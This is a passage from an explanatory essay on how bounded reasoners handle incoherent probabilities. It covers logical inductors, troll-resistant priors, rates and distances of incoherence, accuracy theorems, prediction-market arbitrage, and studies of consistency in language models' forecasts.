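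The order of the traders also affects the price. In the example with two traders, the price was 0.7 because the trader that favoured a high price had three times the weight of the other. If we swap the weights, the price is 0.3. This difference disappears when a proof settles the sentence, but it can last forever if the axioms leave the sentence undecided. All orders satisfy the criterion equally well.

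This dependence on order can affect decisions. Suppose an agent can take either a 5-euro note or a 10-euro note, and uses a logical inductor to predict the result of each choice. An influential early trader might bet that taking the 10 would leave the agent with nothing. The agent then takes the 5, so the bet is never tested and the trader loses no money. Scott Garrabrant raised this as a problem for using logical inductors to make decisions. Others welcome the dependence on order, because it allows equally rational reasoners to have different biases, and perhaps different preferences.

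### A coherent prior that resists manipulation

Demski has studied a reasoner that starts with a joint distribution and conditions it on each new proof, which a logical inductor does not do. Suppose the reasoner's initial distribution is computable and respects "and", "or" and "not", but not every theorem of arithmetic. Someone who chooses which theorems to show it can then manipulate its beliefs without telling it anything false.

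Suppose the reasoner gives A a probability of 0.5. The manipulator, whom Demski calls a troll, looks for a sentence B such that the axioms prove "if A, then B", but the reasoner gives B a probability of only 0.5 given A. When the reasoner learns the implication, it rules out the worlds where A is true and B is false. This removes half of A's probability and none of the probability of "not A", so A's probability falls to 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. Further theorems of this kind lower it to 1/5 and then 1/9. The troll can always find another such theorem as long as the axioms don't refute A, because otherwise the reasoner's probabilities would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no computable assignment can do. With theorems of the form "if not A, then B", the troll can raise A's probability again, as often as it likes.

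*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes Sam Eisenstat's solution. The reasoner imagines that Nature draws sentences at random, with simpler ones more probable, and announces each one unless it contradicts earlier announcements. The check for contradictions uses only "and", "or" and "not". A sentence counts as true if Nature ever announces it. When the reasoner sees a proof of a sentence, it conditions both on the sentence being true and on Nature having announced it next.

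Suppose each random draw has at least a 0.001 chance of being A. Unless the announcements have already ruled A out, the next announcement could be A, so the probability of A can't fall below 0.001. In the same way, the possibility of hearing "not A" keeps the probability of A from getting too close to 1. Eisenstat also proved that the reasoner's beliefs converge to a coherent distribution.

This reasoner has one joint distribution from the start, so its beliefs respect "and", "or" and "not" every day, which a logical inductor can't guarantee. But with a floor of only 0.001, a troll can still move those beliefs a long way. Nature's draws are independent except that they mustn't contradict each other, so a thousand confirmed cases of a pattern give the reasoner little reason to expect the next one. Checking even this limited kind of consistency also requires solving satisfiability problems.

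### Testing advice instead of pricing every sentence

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer stop pricing every sentence and instead consider an agent that faces a series of decisions. Each time, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives the actual reward. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a specific reward for it.

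The agent is rational in this sense if it meets two conditions. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects to get, the agent must test that hypothesis infinitely often, and may disregard it only if those predictions turn out to be too high.

An auction can produce such an agent. The hypotheses bid for the right to make each decision, and the winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between 8 cents and a ticket that pays 1 euro if some remote digit of π is a 7. A hypothesis that bids 50 cents for the ticket wins at first, but it collects only about 10 cents a round on average and soon runs out of money. Hypotheses that bid slightly less than 10 cents survive, so the agent learns to take the ticket and value it at about 10 cents. Every hypothesis also receives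 a small allowance, so that a good one can recover from bad luck.

This agent avoids the trap with the two banknotes, because a hypothesis that promises 10 euros for taking the 10 will outbid the others and prove right. It doesn't need a fixed point, and its computation takes only slightly longer than running the hypotheses. But it gives up most of its beliefs. It estimates the reward of the option it chooses, and needn't have an opinion about A or "not A" unless a decision depends on it. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it can test any one hypothesis less and less often.

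## How much does incoherence cost, and when is it worth removing?

A logical inductor has to avoid only the mistakes that a trader could exploit forever, but a reasoner with a decision to make this week needs to know how much it could lose now from a particular contradiction. Our reasoner gave probabilities of 0.6 to rain, 0.7 to a late train and 0.2 to both, and lost 10 cents to a Dutch book whose tickets paid 1 euro. If the tickets had paid 1,000 euros, the same beliefs would have cost it 100 euros, so the size of the loss doesn't measure how incoherent the beliefs are.

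### Two measures of incoherence

*Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) divides the guaranteed loss by the total amount staked, where the stake on each bet is the most it could lose. Our reasoner could lose 0.60 on the ticket for rain, 0.70 on the ticket for a late train, and 0.80 on the ticket for both, which it sold for 0.20. It therefore staked 2.10 and was certain to lose 0.10, a rate of 4.8%. The bettor on the other side staked 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 on the same tickets, or 0.90 in total, so the 0.10 is a return of 11%. No other set of bets against these beliefs gives a higher rate on either side.

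Incoherence is much more costly in the example of the three rival voters. A reasoner that gives each pair a 0.9 probability of voting differently pays $2.70 for three tickets that return at most $2, so it loses at least 26% of its stake. The bettor who sells the tickets risks 10 cents on each and gains at least 70 cents overall, a return of at least 233%. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish and colleagues, 1999) extends both rates to beliefs stated as intervals.

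The other standard measure is the distance from the reasoner's beliefs to the nearest coherent ones. In the geometric picture, (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) lies just outside the solid of coherent beliefs, whose corners are the four worlds. The nearest face is where P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 1. The reasoner's total is 1.1, so the shortest route to that face lowers P(A) and P(B) and raises P(A and B), each by a third of the excess. The nearest coherent beliefs are therefore about 0.567 for rain, 0.667 for a late train and 0.233 for both, at a distance of 0.058. For the voters, they are 2/3 for each pair, at a distance of 0.40. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which there is exactly one nearest coherent set.

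Neither measure is easy to compute for a long list of beliefs, because computing either one would also show whether the beliefs are coherent. For beliefs about mathematics, the calculation can also require facts that the reasoner is still trying to work out, as with the two secret primes. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, nevertheless propose using such rates as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. They want to represent that uncertainty in a way that allows for people learning just by thinking.

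### A better forecast in every world

Distance has a direct connection with accuracy. Suppose we score a forecast by adding up its squared errors, so that a probability of 0.6 for rain has an error of 0.4² = 0.16 if it rains and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Here are the totals for the reasoner's beliefs before and after the repair:

| World | Original beliefs | Nearest coherent beliefs | Reduction in error |
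|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, late train | 0.890 | 0.887 | 0.0033 |
| Rain, punctual train | 0.690 | 0.687 | 0.0033 |
| No rain, late train | 0.490 | 0.487 | 0.0033 |
| Neither | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.0700 |

The repaired beliefs do better whatever happens. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total error in every world. No forecast has a lower total error in every world than a coherent one.

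For squared error, the proof uses school geometry. A forecast's total error in a world is its squared distance from that world's corner. Draw a triangle between the original forecast, the nearest coherent forecast and any corner of the solid. The angle at the nearest coherent forecast must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step from there towards the corner would stay inside the solid and be closer to the original. By Pythagoras, the original's squared distance from the corner therefore exceeds the nearest coherent forecast's by at least the squared distance between the two forecasts. In our example that is 0.0033, the minimum reduction in the table.

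The theorem also covers other measures of error, provided they are *proper*, which means a forecaster expects the lowest error from reporting honestly. Predd and colleagues illustrate this with someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.6. Under squared error, this person's expected error is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. Under the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the expected error is 0.48 for the honest report and 0.47 for the exaggerated one, so that measure isn't proper. Different proper measures define distance differently and can pick out different coherent forecasts.

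A guaranteed improvement may be tiny. In three of the four worlds, the repair removes less than 1% of the reasoner's error. If the reasoner had instead read a weather report, raised its probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.9, and then seen rain, its error would have fallen by 0.15, or 45 times as much. For the voters, the repair removes at least 0.163, about a fifth of the error when two pairs differ.

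The repaired beliefs lie on the surface of the solid, where the world with neither rain nor a late train has probability 0. Taken literally, this means the reasoner is now certain that it will rain or the train will be late. That is better than the probability of 1.1 its original beliefs implied, but the reasoner still shouldn't rely heavily on this certainty.

### Going only part of the way

A bounded reasoner may be unable to find the nearest coherent beliefs, but the philosophers Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona have argued that getting closer to them is still worthwhile. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* summarises Staffel's result as showing that there is always a way to move incoherent beliefs towards coherence that is guaranteed to make them more accurate and less open to Dutch books.

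In our example, a straight line to the nearest coherent beliefs is such a route. Halfway along it, the reasoner's beliefs are 0.583, 0.683 and 0.217, and the rate of guaranteed loss has fallen from 4.8% to 2.4%. The guaranteed reduction in error is already 0.0025, three quarters of what the full repair would achieve, because halving the distance cuts its square to a quarter.

Other ways of making beliefs coherent have no such guarantee. The reasoner could keep 0.6 and 0.7 and raise the probability that it rains and the train is late to 0.3. This lowers the error from 0.89 to 0.74 if both happen, but raises it by 0.05 in each of the other three worlds. Even enforcing the simplest rule, that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, can increase the error. Suppose the reasoner gives a true claim 0.9 and its negation 0.2, for a total error of 0.05. If it keeps the 0.2 and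 lowers the 0.9 to 0.8, its beliefs become coherent but the error rises to 0.08. If it instead subtracts 0.05 from each figure, the error falls to 0.045, and it would also have fallen if the claim had been false.

The geometric argument applies even to a reasoner that can check only one rule at a time. Every world obeys the rule, so moving to the nearest beliefs that obey it lowers the total squared error in every world, even if those beliefs still break other rules. If the repair creates a new contradiction elsewhere, repairing that one in the same way lowers the total again. The reasoner can stop after any number of repairs and keep the reduction in error. But it has to spread each change over all the beliefs the rule involves, instead of changing only one.

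The guarantee covers the total error, so one belief can get worse while the total improves. If it does rain, lowering the probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.567 makes that belief less accurate, and a reasoner that only has to decide whether to take an umbrella doesn't benefit from the lower total error. Konek uses scoring rules instead of Dutch books to measure how well beliefs guide action. If the rules for accuracy and for guidance are similar enough, some way of moving towards coherence is sure to improve both.

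Learning can undo progress towards coherence. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) points out that ordinary Bayesian updating may make an incoherent reasoner more or less coherent, depending on what it observes. Suppose a reasoner gives probability 0.7 to a train being late, split into 0.5 with rain and 0.2 without. It gives 0.3 to the train being on time, but splits this into 0.12 with rain and 0.24 without, which add up to 0.36. If the train is late, the reasoner divides the first two parts by 0.7, and its new probabilities for rain and no rain correctly add up to 1. If the train is on time, it divides the other two by 0.3 and gets 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.2, so the error has grown from 0.06 to 0.2. The paper concludes that ranking people's rationality by how nearly coherent they are makes the ranking depend too much on luck.

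### Do people pay for being incoherent?

Researchers have used the connection between coherence and accuracy to improve human forecasts. In 2013 Christopher Karvetski, David Mandel and two colleagues described a method in which each forecaster also gives probabilities for some related events. The method moves each person's answers to nearby coherent ones, then averages them, giving more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent. In data from two studies, the result was up to 30% more accurate than a plain average.

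In 2018, Mandel, Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tried a similar adjustment on intelligence analysts' judgments of the probabilities of competing hypotheses. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 1, then averaged them across analysts. The mean error fell by 61%, but that figure combines the effects of both steps, and averaging usually reduces error even without any adjustment.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked for evidence that incoherence harms people and found very little. They searched for cases of *money pumping*, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is charged a little for each swap. None of the 107 articles they found showed this happening to a person. They also reviewed 1,036 articles on *preference reversals*, in which people choose one lottery but put a higher price on another. Only four tested whether the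 reversals cost people anything. In those studies, people mostly stopped reversing their preferences, or lost less by it, once an experimenter began to exploit them. In one group, the number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three rounds.

They also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of costly incoherence. They received ten studies in reply and thought one deserved a closer look. In it, people placing hypothetical bets treated "A and B" as more probable than A. An older experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found much the same with real payoffs. Neither study tested whether people would keep making the mistake if someone exploited it.

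This is weaker evidence against coherence than it may seem. Most of the searches concerned inconsistent preferences rather than inconsistent probabilities. Arkes and colleagues stress that a lack of evidence for costs isn't evidence that there are none, since many researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test. Also, people who learn to avoid a trap have usually lost something to it first.

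One study they discuss does concern probabilities. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. The researchers checked the answers against Bayes' rule and the medical evidence, and found no correlation between consistency and accuracy. The most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The men's beliefs about the test also didn't explain whether they had taken it.

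The theorem of Predd and colleagues is compatible with this. It compares a person's beliefs with a version of them corrected to be coherent, and implies nothing about whether coherent people know more than incoherent ones. But giving more weight to coherent forecasters assumes that they do. The prostate screening results suggest that this assumption can fail, at least on a subject where people can be consistently misinformed.

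Arkes and colleagues also argue that achieving full consistency would take too long. Someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances has 3,000 beliefs and 4,498,500 pairs to compare. At one second per pair and eight hours a day, this would take 157 days, not the more than six years they estimate. Their point still holds, because comparing pairs can miss a contradiction altogether, as the three-voter example shows.

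### Contradictory prices in prediction markets

A prediction market provides a better test, because contradictions there can cost people money. People trade tickets on future events, and anyone who notices incoherent prices can make a Dutch book against whoever is offering them, which traders call *arbitrage*.

In some markets, a program always offers to trade. The best-known design is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders have bought q tickets on a world, the program gives that world a weight of e^(q/b), where b is a constant that controls how fast prices move. The world's price is its weight divided by the total weight of all worlds. With b = 10 and two worlds, rain and no rain, both prices start at 0.50. Someone who buys ten tickets on rain pays 6.20 and raises rain's price to 0.73. The prices always come from one joint distribution, so there is never any arbitrage.

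These prices are hard to compute because the total includes every world, and a race with twenty horses has about 2.4 × 10^18 possible finishing orders. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that computing the prices is #P-hard even if traders may bet only on which horse finishes in which position. Someone who bought the right tickets could work out from the prices how many ways there are to put every horse in a position from its own list of permitted ones, and no known method counts these quickly. Matching traders who want opposite sides of such bets, without an automatic market maker, takes only polynomial time. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to a wider family of pricing rules.

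Most exchanges avoid the problem by pricing each ticket separately. *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock, 2012) gives the example of the Irish exchange Intrade, whose system allowed a ticket on Mitt Romney winning the first five primaries, including Iowa, to cost more than a ticket on him winning Iowa.

Their own market maker is a compromise. It prices small groups of tickets separately, which is fast, and checks the prices against a limited set of rules. One rule is that a combination of events can't be more probable than any of its parts. Others set lower and upper limits on the probability of "A or B or C", based on the probabilities of single events and pairs. When the prices break a rule, some bundle of tickets costs less than it is certain to pay, so the market maker buys that bundle until the prices satisfy the rule again.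 Some arbitrage may remain, because the rules don't cover everything that coherence requires.

They tested this on a survey in which 16,000 people had given more than 300,000 probabilities before the 2008 American presidential election, for events such as one party winning both Ohio and Florida. They treated each answer as a trader with a fixed budget, who bought tickets until the price matched the answer or the money ran out. On the ten states where they could also compute Hanson's exact prices, the compromise was more accurate than separate pricing except when budgets were very small. It had the best squared error of the three methods and did about as well as the exact method on the logarithmic score. The exact method couldn't handle more than 20 states.

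Removing part of the incoherence generally improved the forecasts, but for combinations of exactly two events, adding the more elaborate rules to the simple ones made the results slightly worse. Some of the benefit came from undoing extreme bets. When a trader with a large budget pushed a price close to 0 or 1, the related prices pulled it back at once, whereas under the other methods it stayed there until later traders moved it. Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues then ran the system with real users during the 2012 elections (*A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*). Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) later used integer programming, a general search technique, to look for arbitrage-free prices.

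The market maker in *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) has a restricted design instead. It stores one number for each event and one for each pair, or 45,150 numbers for three hundred events, and computes every price from the resulting joint distribution. Its prices are coherent, but it can't learn a pattern that appears only in groups of three or more events. For example, it would treat the lamp and its two coins as independent, as the best tree did. On the exchange Kalshi, dealers quote prices for combined bets on request, and Rana and colleagues note that these quotes can make a combination more expensive than one of its parts.

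#### What traders earned

Polymarket is a large exchange on which people bet on elections, sport and much else. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched its records for arbitrage in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They estimated that traders had made about 40 million dollars:

| Source of the contradiction | Estimated profit |
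|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | $10.6 million |
| Several outcomes of one event, only one of which can happen | $29.0 million |
| Two separate but logically linked events | $0.1 million |

The third kind is the hardest to find. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to compare 46,360 pairs of markets about the American election, then checked its suggestions by hand and confirmed 13 linked pairs. Traders had profited from only five of them. Contradictions that are hard to find may therefore do little harm, since few people find them. But the search covered only pairs of markets with the same closing date and topic, and the linked markets had little money in them.

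The totals depend heavily on what counts as arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues grouped everything a trader bought within about an hour, so they could also have counted someone who bought one side of a bet, watched the price move, and then bought the other. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, required a complete set of tickets bought within ten minutes, or an exchange of tickets confirmed by Polymarket's records. They left out contradictions between a claim and its negation, because both sides trade in what is effectively a single market. For the same year, they found $291,424 in arbitrage, about a hundredth of the comparable $29 million under the broader definition. Polymarket's trading volume around the 2024 election was more than $3.7 billion, so on the stricter count incoherent prices cost very little relative to the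 amount traded.

Gebele and colleagues also found that contradictions last longer when it is inconvenient to profit from them. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will win. A ticket against A and a ticket against B together pay 2 dollars if C wins and 1 dollar otherwise, so they are worth the same as 1 dollar plus a ticket on C. Polymarket lets traders exchange one for the other immediately in that direction. If the two tickets cost 1.10 dollars and a ticket on C sells for 0.15, the trader makes 5 cents and has the money back within seconds. Polymarket doesn't offer the reverse exchange, so when tickets on A, B and C together cost less than 1 dollar, traders usually have to buy all three and wait for the result.

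In samples from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues counted 36 contradictions of the first kind and 2,098 of the second. The logic is the same in both directions, which suggests that the difference came from how soon a trader could collect. However, the comparison isn't an experiment, and a contradiction can disappear for reasons unrelated to arbitrage.

### Good reasons for incoherent answers

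According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that theories of rational choice should describe behaviour that is possible with the information and computing power people actually have. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made this idea precise in 1995 with bounded optimality, the standard mentioned in the first section. A program is *bounded-optimal* for a given machine and environment if no other program that runs on that machine would do better on average in that environment. By this standard, a program with contradictory beliefs can do better than a consistent one that answers too late.

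The *Bayesian sampler*, a model of human judgment that Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater published in 2020, shows how a sensible reasoner could end up incoherent. In this model, people have a coherent picture of the world but can't read probabilities from it directly, so they imagine a few cases and count. If they imagine five mornings and the train is late on four, the count suggests a probability of 0.8. Such a small sample is unreliable, so they pull the estimate towards 0.5, for example by adding one late train and one on-time train to the count, which gives (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 0.71.

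We can apply this to the small rain network, in which the train is late with probability 0.70, made up of 0.54 with rain and 0.16 without. If the reasoner imagines five new mornings for each question, its average answers are:

| Question | Model's probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| The train is late | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| It rains and the train is late | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| It is dry and the train is late | 0.16 | 0.26 |

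The last two answers should add up to the first, but on average they add up to 0.79. The adjustment that causes this mismatch also makes the answers more accurate, lowering the expected squared error, summed over the three questions, from 0.119 with the raw proportions to 0.073. The raw proportions would have agreed on average, but any particular set of them would usually have conflicted, because each came from a different sample.

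This is consistent with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which guarantees that for any incoherent set of answers the reasoner gives, some coherent set would be better. The reasoner could make its answers coherent fairly easily by using the same five mornings for all three questions and making one adjustment to the joint distribution. But it would have to remember those mornings, and in daily life the questions may come weeks apart.

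The model also predicts which rules of probability people will break. The pull towards 0.5 cancels out for a claim and its negation, so those answers should add up to about 1 on average. It doesn't cancel when someone divides an event into parts. An earlier theory, in which people have a coherent model but sometimes miscount, makes the same average predictions as this one for simple events and for combinations with "and" and "or". Zhu and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on conditional probabilities, where the theories differ, and their model fitted the average answers better. Which theory best fits the spread of an individual's answers depends on how many cases we assume the person imagines.

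### When a repair pays for itself

Under bounded optimality, a reasoner should repair a contradiction when the expected improvement in its decisions outweighs the computation required. In the railway strike example, the reasoner put the probability of a late train at 0.70 when asked directly, but its probabilities for a late train with a strike and a late train without one added up to 0.73.

Suppose a late train would cost the reasoner 20 euros, and it can avoid the risk by paying 10 euros for a taxi. It should take the taxi if the probability that the train is late is above 0.5. Its two estimates of that probability are both above 0.5, so finding out which is right has no value for this decision.

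Now suppose the taxi costs 14.40 euros, which moves the threshold to 0.72. The reasoner would then take the train based on the direct answer but the taxi based on the sum. If 0.73 is right, the train has an expected cost of 14.60, so taking the taxi saves 20 cents. If the reasoner thinks each figure is equally likely to be right and would otherwise take the train, removing the inconsistency is worth 10 cents. That justifies 20 seconds of thought if time is valued at 18 euros an hour. A commuter who faces the same choice on 200 days a year could reasonably spend an hour on it.

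Estimating the value of a repair also takes computation, so a reasoner that tried to do it exactly for every contradiction would be no better off. It needs signs that are quick to check, such as whether the conflicting answers lead to different decisions, as they did with the more expensive taxi, or whether many later decisions will depend on the same belief.

Contradictions do more harm when someone else chooses the questions, because a bettor may ask about exactly the beliefs that conflict. The reasoner can then repair its beliefs or limit its stakes. If it stakes at most 21 euros in total on rain and late trains, then at a rate of 4.8% no one can use the contradiction to guarantee a profit of more than 1 euro.

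## How incoherent are language models' probability judgments?

Because coherence doesn't depend on the facts, researchers can test a language model by asking it related questions and comparing its answers. They might ask how likely a train is to be late, then ask in a new conversation how likely it is to be on time. They start a new conversation because a model that can see its first answer can just subtract it from 1.

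In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed tests like this for tasks where nobody can check the answers directly, such as forecasts for 2035 or the judgments of a chess program that plays better than any human. One such program, Leela Chess Zero, sometimes changed its estimate of who was winning when they rotated or mirrored a board without pawns, which makes no difference to the game. On a scale from −1 for certain loss to 1 for certain win, the estimate moved by more than 0.5 in about one position in 1,100.

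Language models' probability judgments are hard to test for coherence because the same prompt can produce different numbers on different runs, and rewording a question without changing its meaning can also shift them. Some contradictions disappear when researchers average the answers over several wordings, but others persist.

How the researcher gets the probability also matters. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The researcher can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of "yes" as the next token, or ask the model to write down a number. These two *readouts* of the same model can disagree.

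### From GPT-3.5 to o1-mini

Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on 380 forecasting questions, each in several variants. They scored contradictions from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. The table gives the share of tests that produced a strong contradiction:

| Test | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| The same claim in other words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
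| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third test covers predictions for successive years of quantities such as the men's 100-metre world record, which can't get slower. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on everything except Bayes' rule. The Bayes' rule scores aren't comparable with the others, because they are the square root of the difference between P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A), so a difference of 0.04 reaches the threshold of 0.2. Randomness explained less than 20% of the strong contradictions.

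Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the errors. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 to estimate probabilities for 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. Coherent estimates satisfy P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), and the models came fairly close to this on average. Coherent estimates also satisfy P(A) + P(B and not A) = P(A or B), but in the models' estimates the left side was usually larger than the right.

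People make the same errors. The Bayesian sampler from the previous section and the rival theory in which people miscount both predict them, and the models' answers didn't fit either theory better. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would show the same pattern in an extreme form. The larger model in each family deviated less, but none was coherent.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to ten rules and measured every violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee against a Hanson-type market maker that quoted the model's probabilities. If a model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, the guaranteed profit is about 1 cent when the market maker has a 1-dollar subsidy. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.1 away from adding up to 1, but they allow a profit of nearly 6 cents because this market maker gives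 more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

Anything of 1 cent or more counted as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed on 58% of the pairs of claims and negations drawn from forecasting websites and 52% of those from news articles. It failed the rule for "A and B" only about a quarter of the time, but that rule is easier to satisfy because it allows any value within a range.

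More consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. Violations of the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) predicted forecasting error best, with correlations of 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. Violations of the negation rule, that P(A) and P(not A) sum to 1, predicted it poorly, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues note that part of the link exists because better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, and that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes several of the consistency tests.

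### Betting against fifteen models

Testing one rule at a time can miss a contradiction like the one about the three rival voters. Andrews and Sarkar instead asked a model 14 questions about a stock's next-day return, each in a separate session, and used a linear program to find the best Dutch book against all the answers at once.

In one case a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a stock falling by up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to it rising by less than one, and 0.8167 to the return being in either range. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range gains 0.0111 whatever the stock does.

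They measured incoherence by this guaranteed profit, with the bets adding up to one ticket. The profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. If it is 0.0111, someone could make all the answers coherent by changing each by at most 0.0111, and no smaller limit would be enough.

Across 15 models and 100 combinations of stock and date, the average distance from coherence ranged from 0.002 (0.2 percentage points) for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 (about 20 points) for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent ones again tended to be more accurate.

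Andrews and Sarkar ran their more detailed experiments on GPT-OSS-120B alone. 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions, so randomness wasn't the main problem. The model was less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, and when the user added irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". The most harmful remarks, a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and an expression of optimism, raised its incoherence about tenfold. Someone who is optimistic about a stock may know something, but a coherent forecaster who took that into account would adjust all 14 probabilities together.

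### Reasoning through a hidden cause

Potash tested a harder skill in October 2026. In each problem, a model has to infer an unstated fact from some records and then use that fact to judge something else.

In one problem, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The records include how each source's earlier reports turned out. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that the plant won't close, so its reliability affects how likely the closure is. The correct probabilities are:

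- The Gazette is careful: 0.258
- The Gazette is careless: 0.742
- The plant closes, if the Gazette is careful: 0.114
- The plant closes, if the Gazette is careless: 0.374

By the law of total probability, the plant closes with probability 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked each model for these four figures and for the probability of closure, each in a separate conversation, and compared the model's direct answer with the probability implied by its other four answers.

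He measured the gap in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A model that got the four figures right but answered 0.35 to the direct question would have a gap of about 0.20. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, but far fewer near 0% or 100%. A move from 1% to 2% is therefore about as large in log-odds as one from 33% to 50%.

To separate noise from persistent incoherence, he asked some questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Gaps of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 average out to zero, which suggests that the model is unstable but has no settled contradiction. Gaps of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 suggest that it does have one. Even a coherent but noisy model would rarely average exactly zero over three wordings, so he corrected for that:

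persistent gap² = (average over questions of the squared mean gap) − (noise variance)/3

Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts:

| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
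| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap is clearly above zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. DeepSeek's persistent gap is larger than its mean gap because squaring gives more weight to large errors, and DeepSeek was almost exact on most problems but far off on a few. GLM and Gemini have the same mean gap, but Potash reads GLM's as mostly instability and Gemini's as more settled. That may be right, but the confidence intervals for their persistent gaps overlap a good deal (0 to 0.25 for GLM and 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini).

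The models had little trouble when a short problem stated every number. The largest gaps came from longer chains of claims described in phrases such as "almost always correct", where the average gap was 0.80 for Haiku, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT. Haiku and Gemini averaged only about 0.1 on simpler problems that also used words instead of numbers, so vague wording alone wasn't the main cause. The models didn't share a bias, since Haiku's direct answers were on average higher than its other answers implied and Gemini's were lower.

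In one problem, a table listed 300 batteries from two production lines. DeepSeek had to estimate what fraction of the batteries would keep most of their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. It answered 0.6735, which is the rate among the batteries that had actually been charged slowly. That rate is too high because slow charging was used mostly on the line whose batteries lasted better. DeepSeek's own answers about the two lines implied the correct figure, 0.605.

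#### Gaps and errors

In every model, direct answers were less accurate when the gap was large. Depending on the model, their average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. Potash points out that some of this is unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same thing are 0.5 apart, at least one is off by 0.25 or more. The ratios for GPT and Opus are also unreliable, because GPT had only two gaps above 0.5 and Opus only four.

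A gap between a model's direct estimate and the one implied by its other answers doesn't show which to trust. In Gemini's worst cases, the implied estimate was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but in Haiku's it was closer only 28% of the time. Over all the problems, the implied estimate was closer less than half the time for every model.

#### Does more reasoning help?

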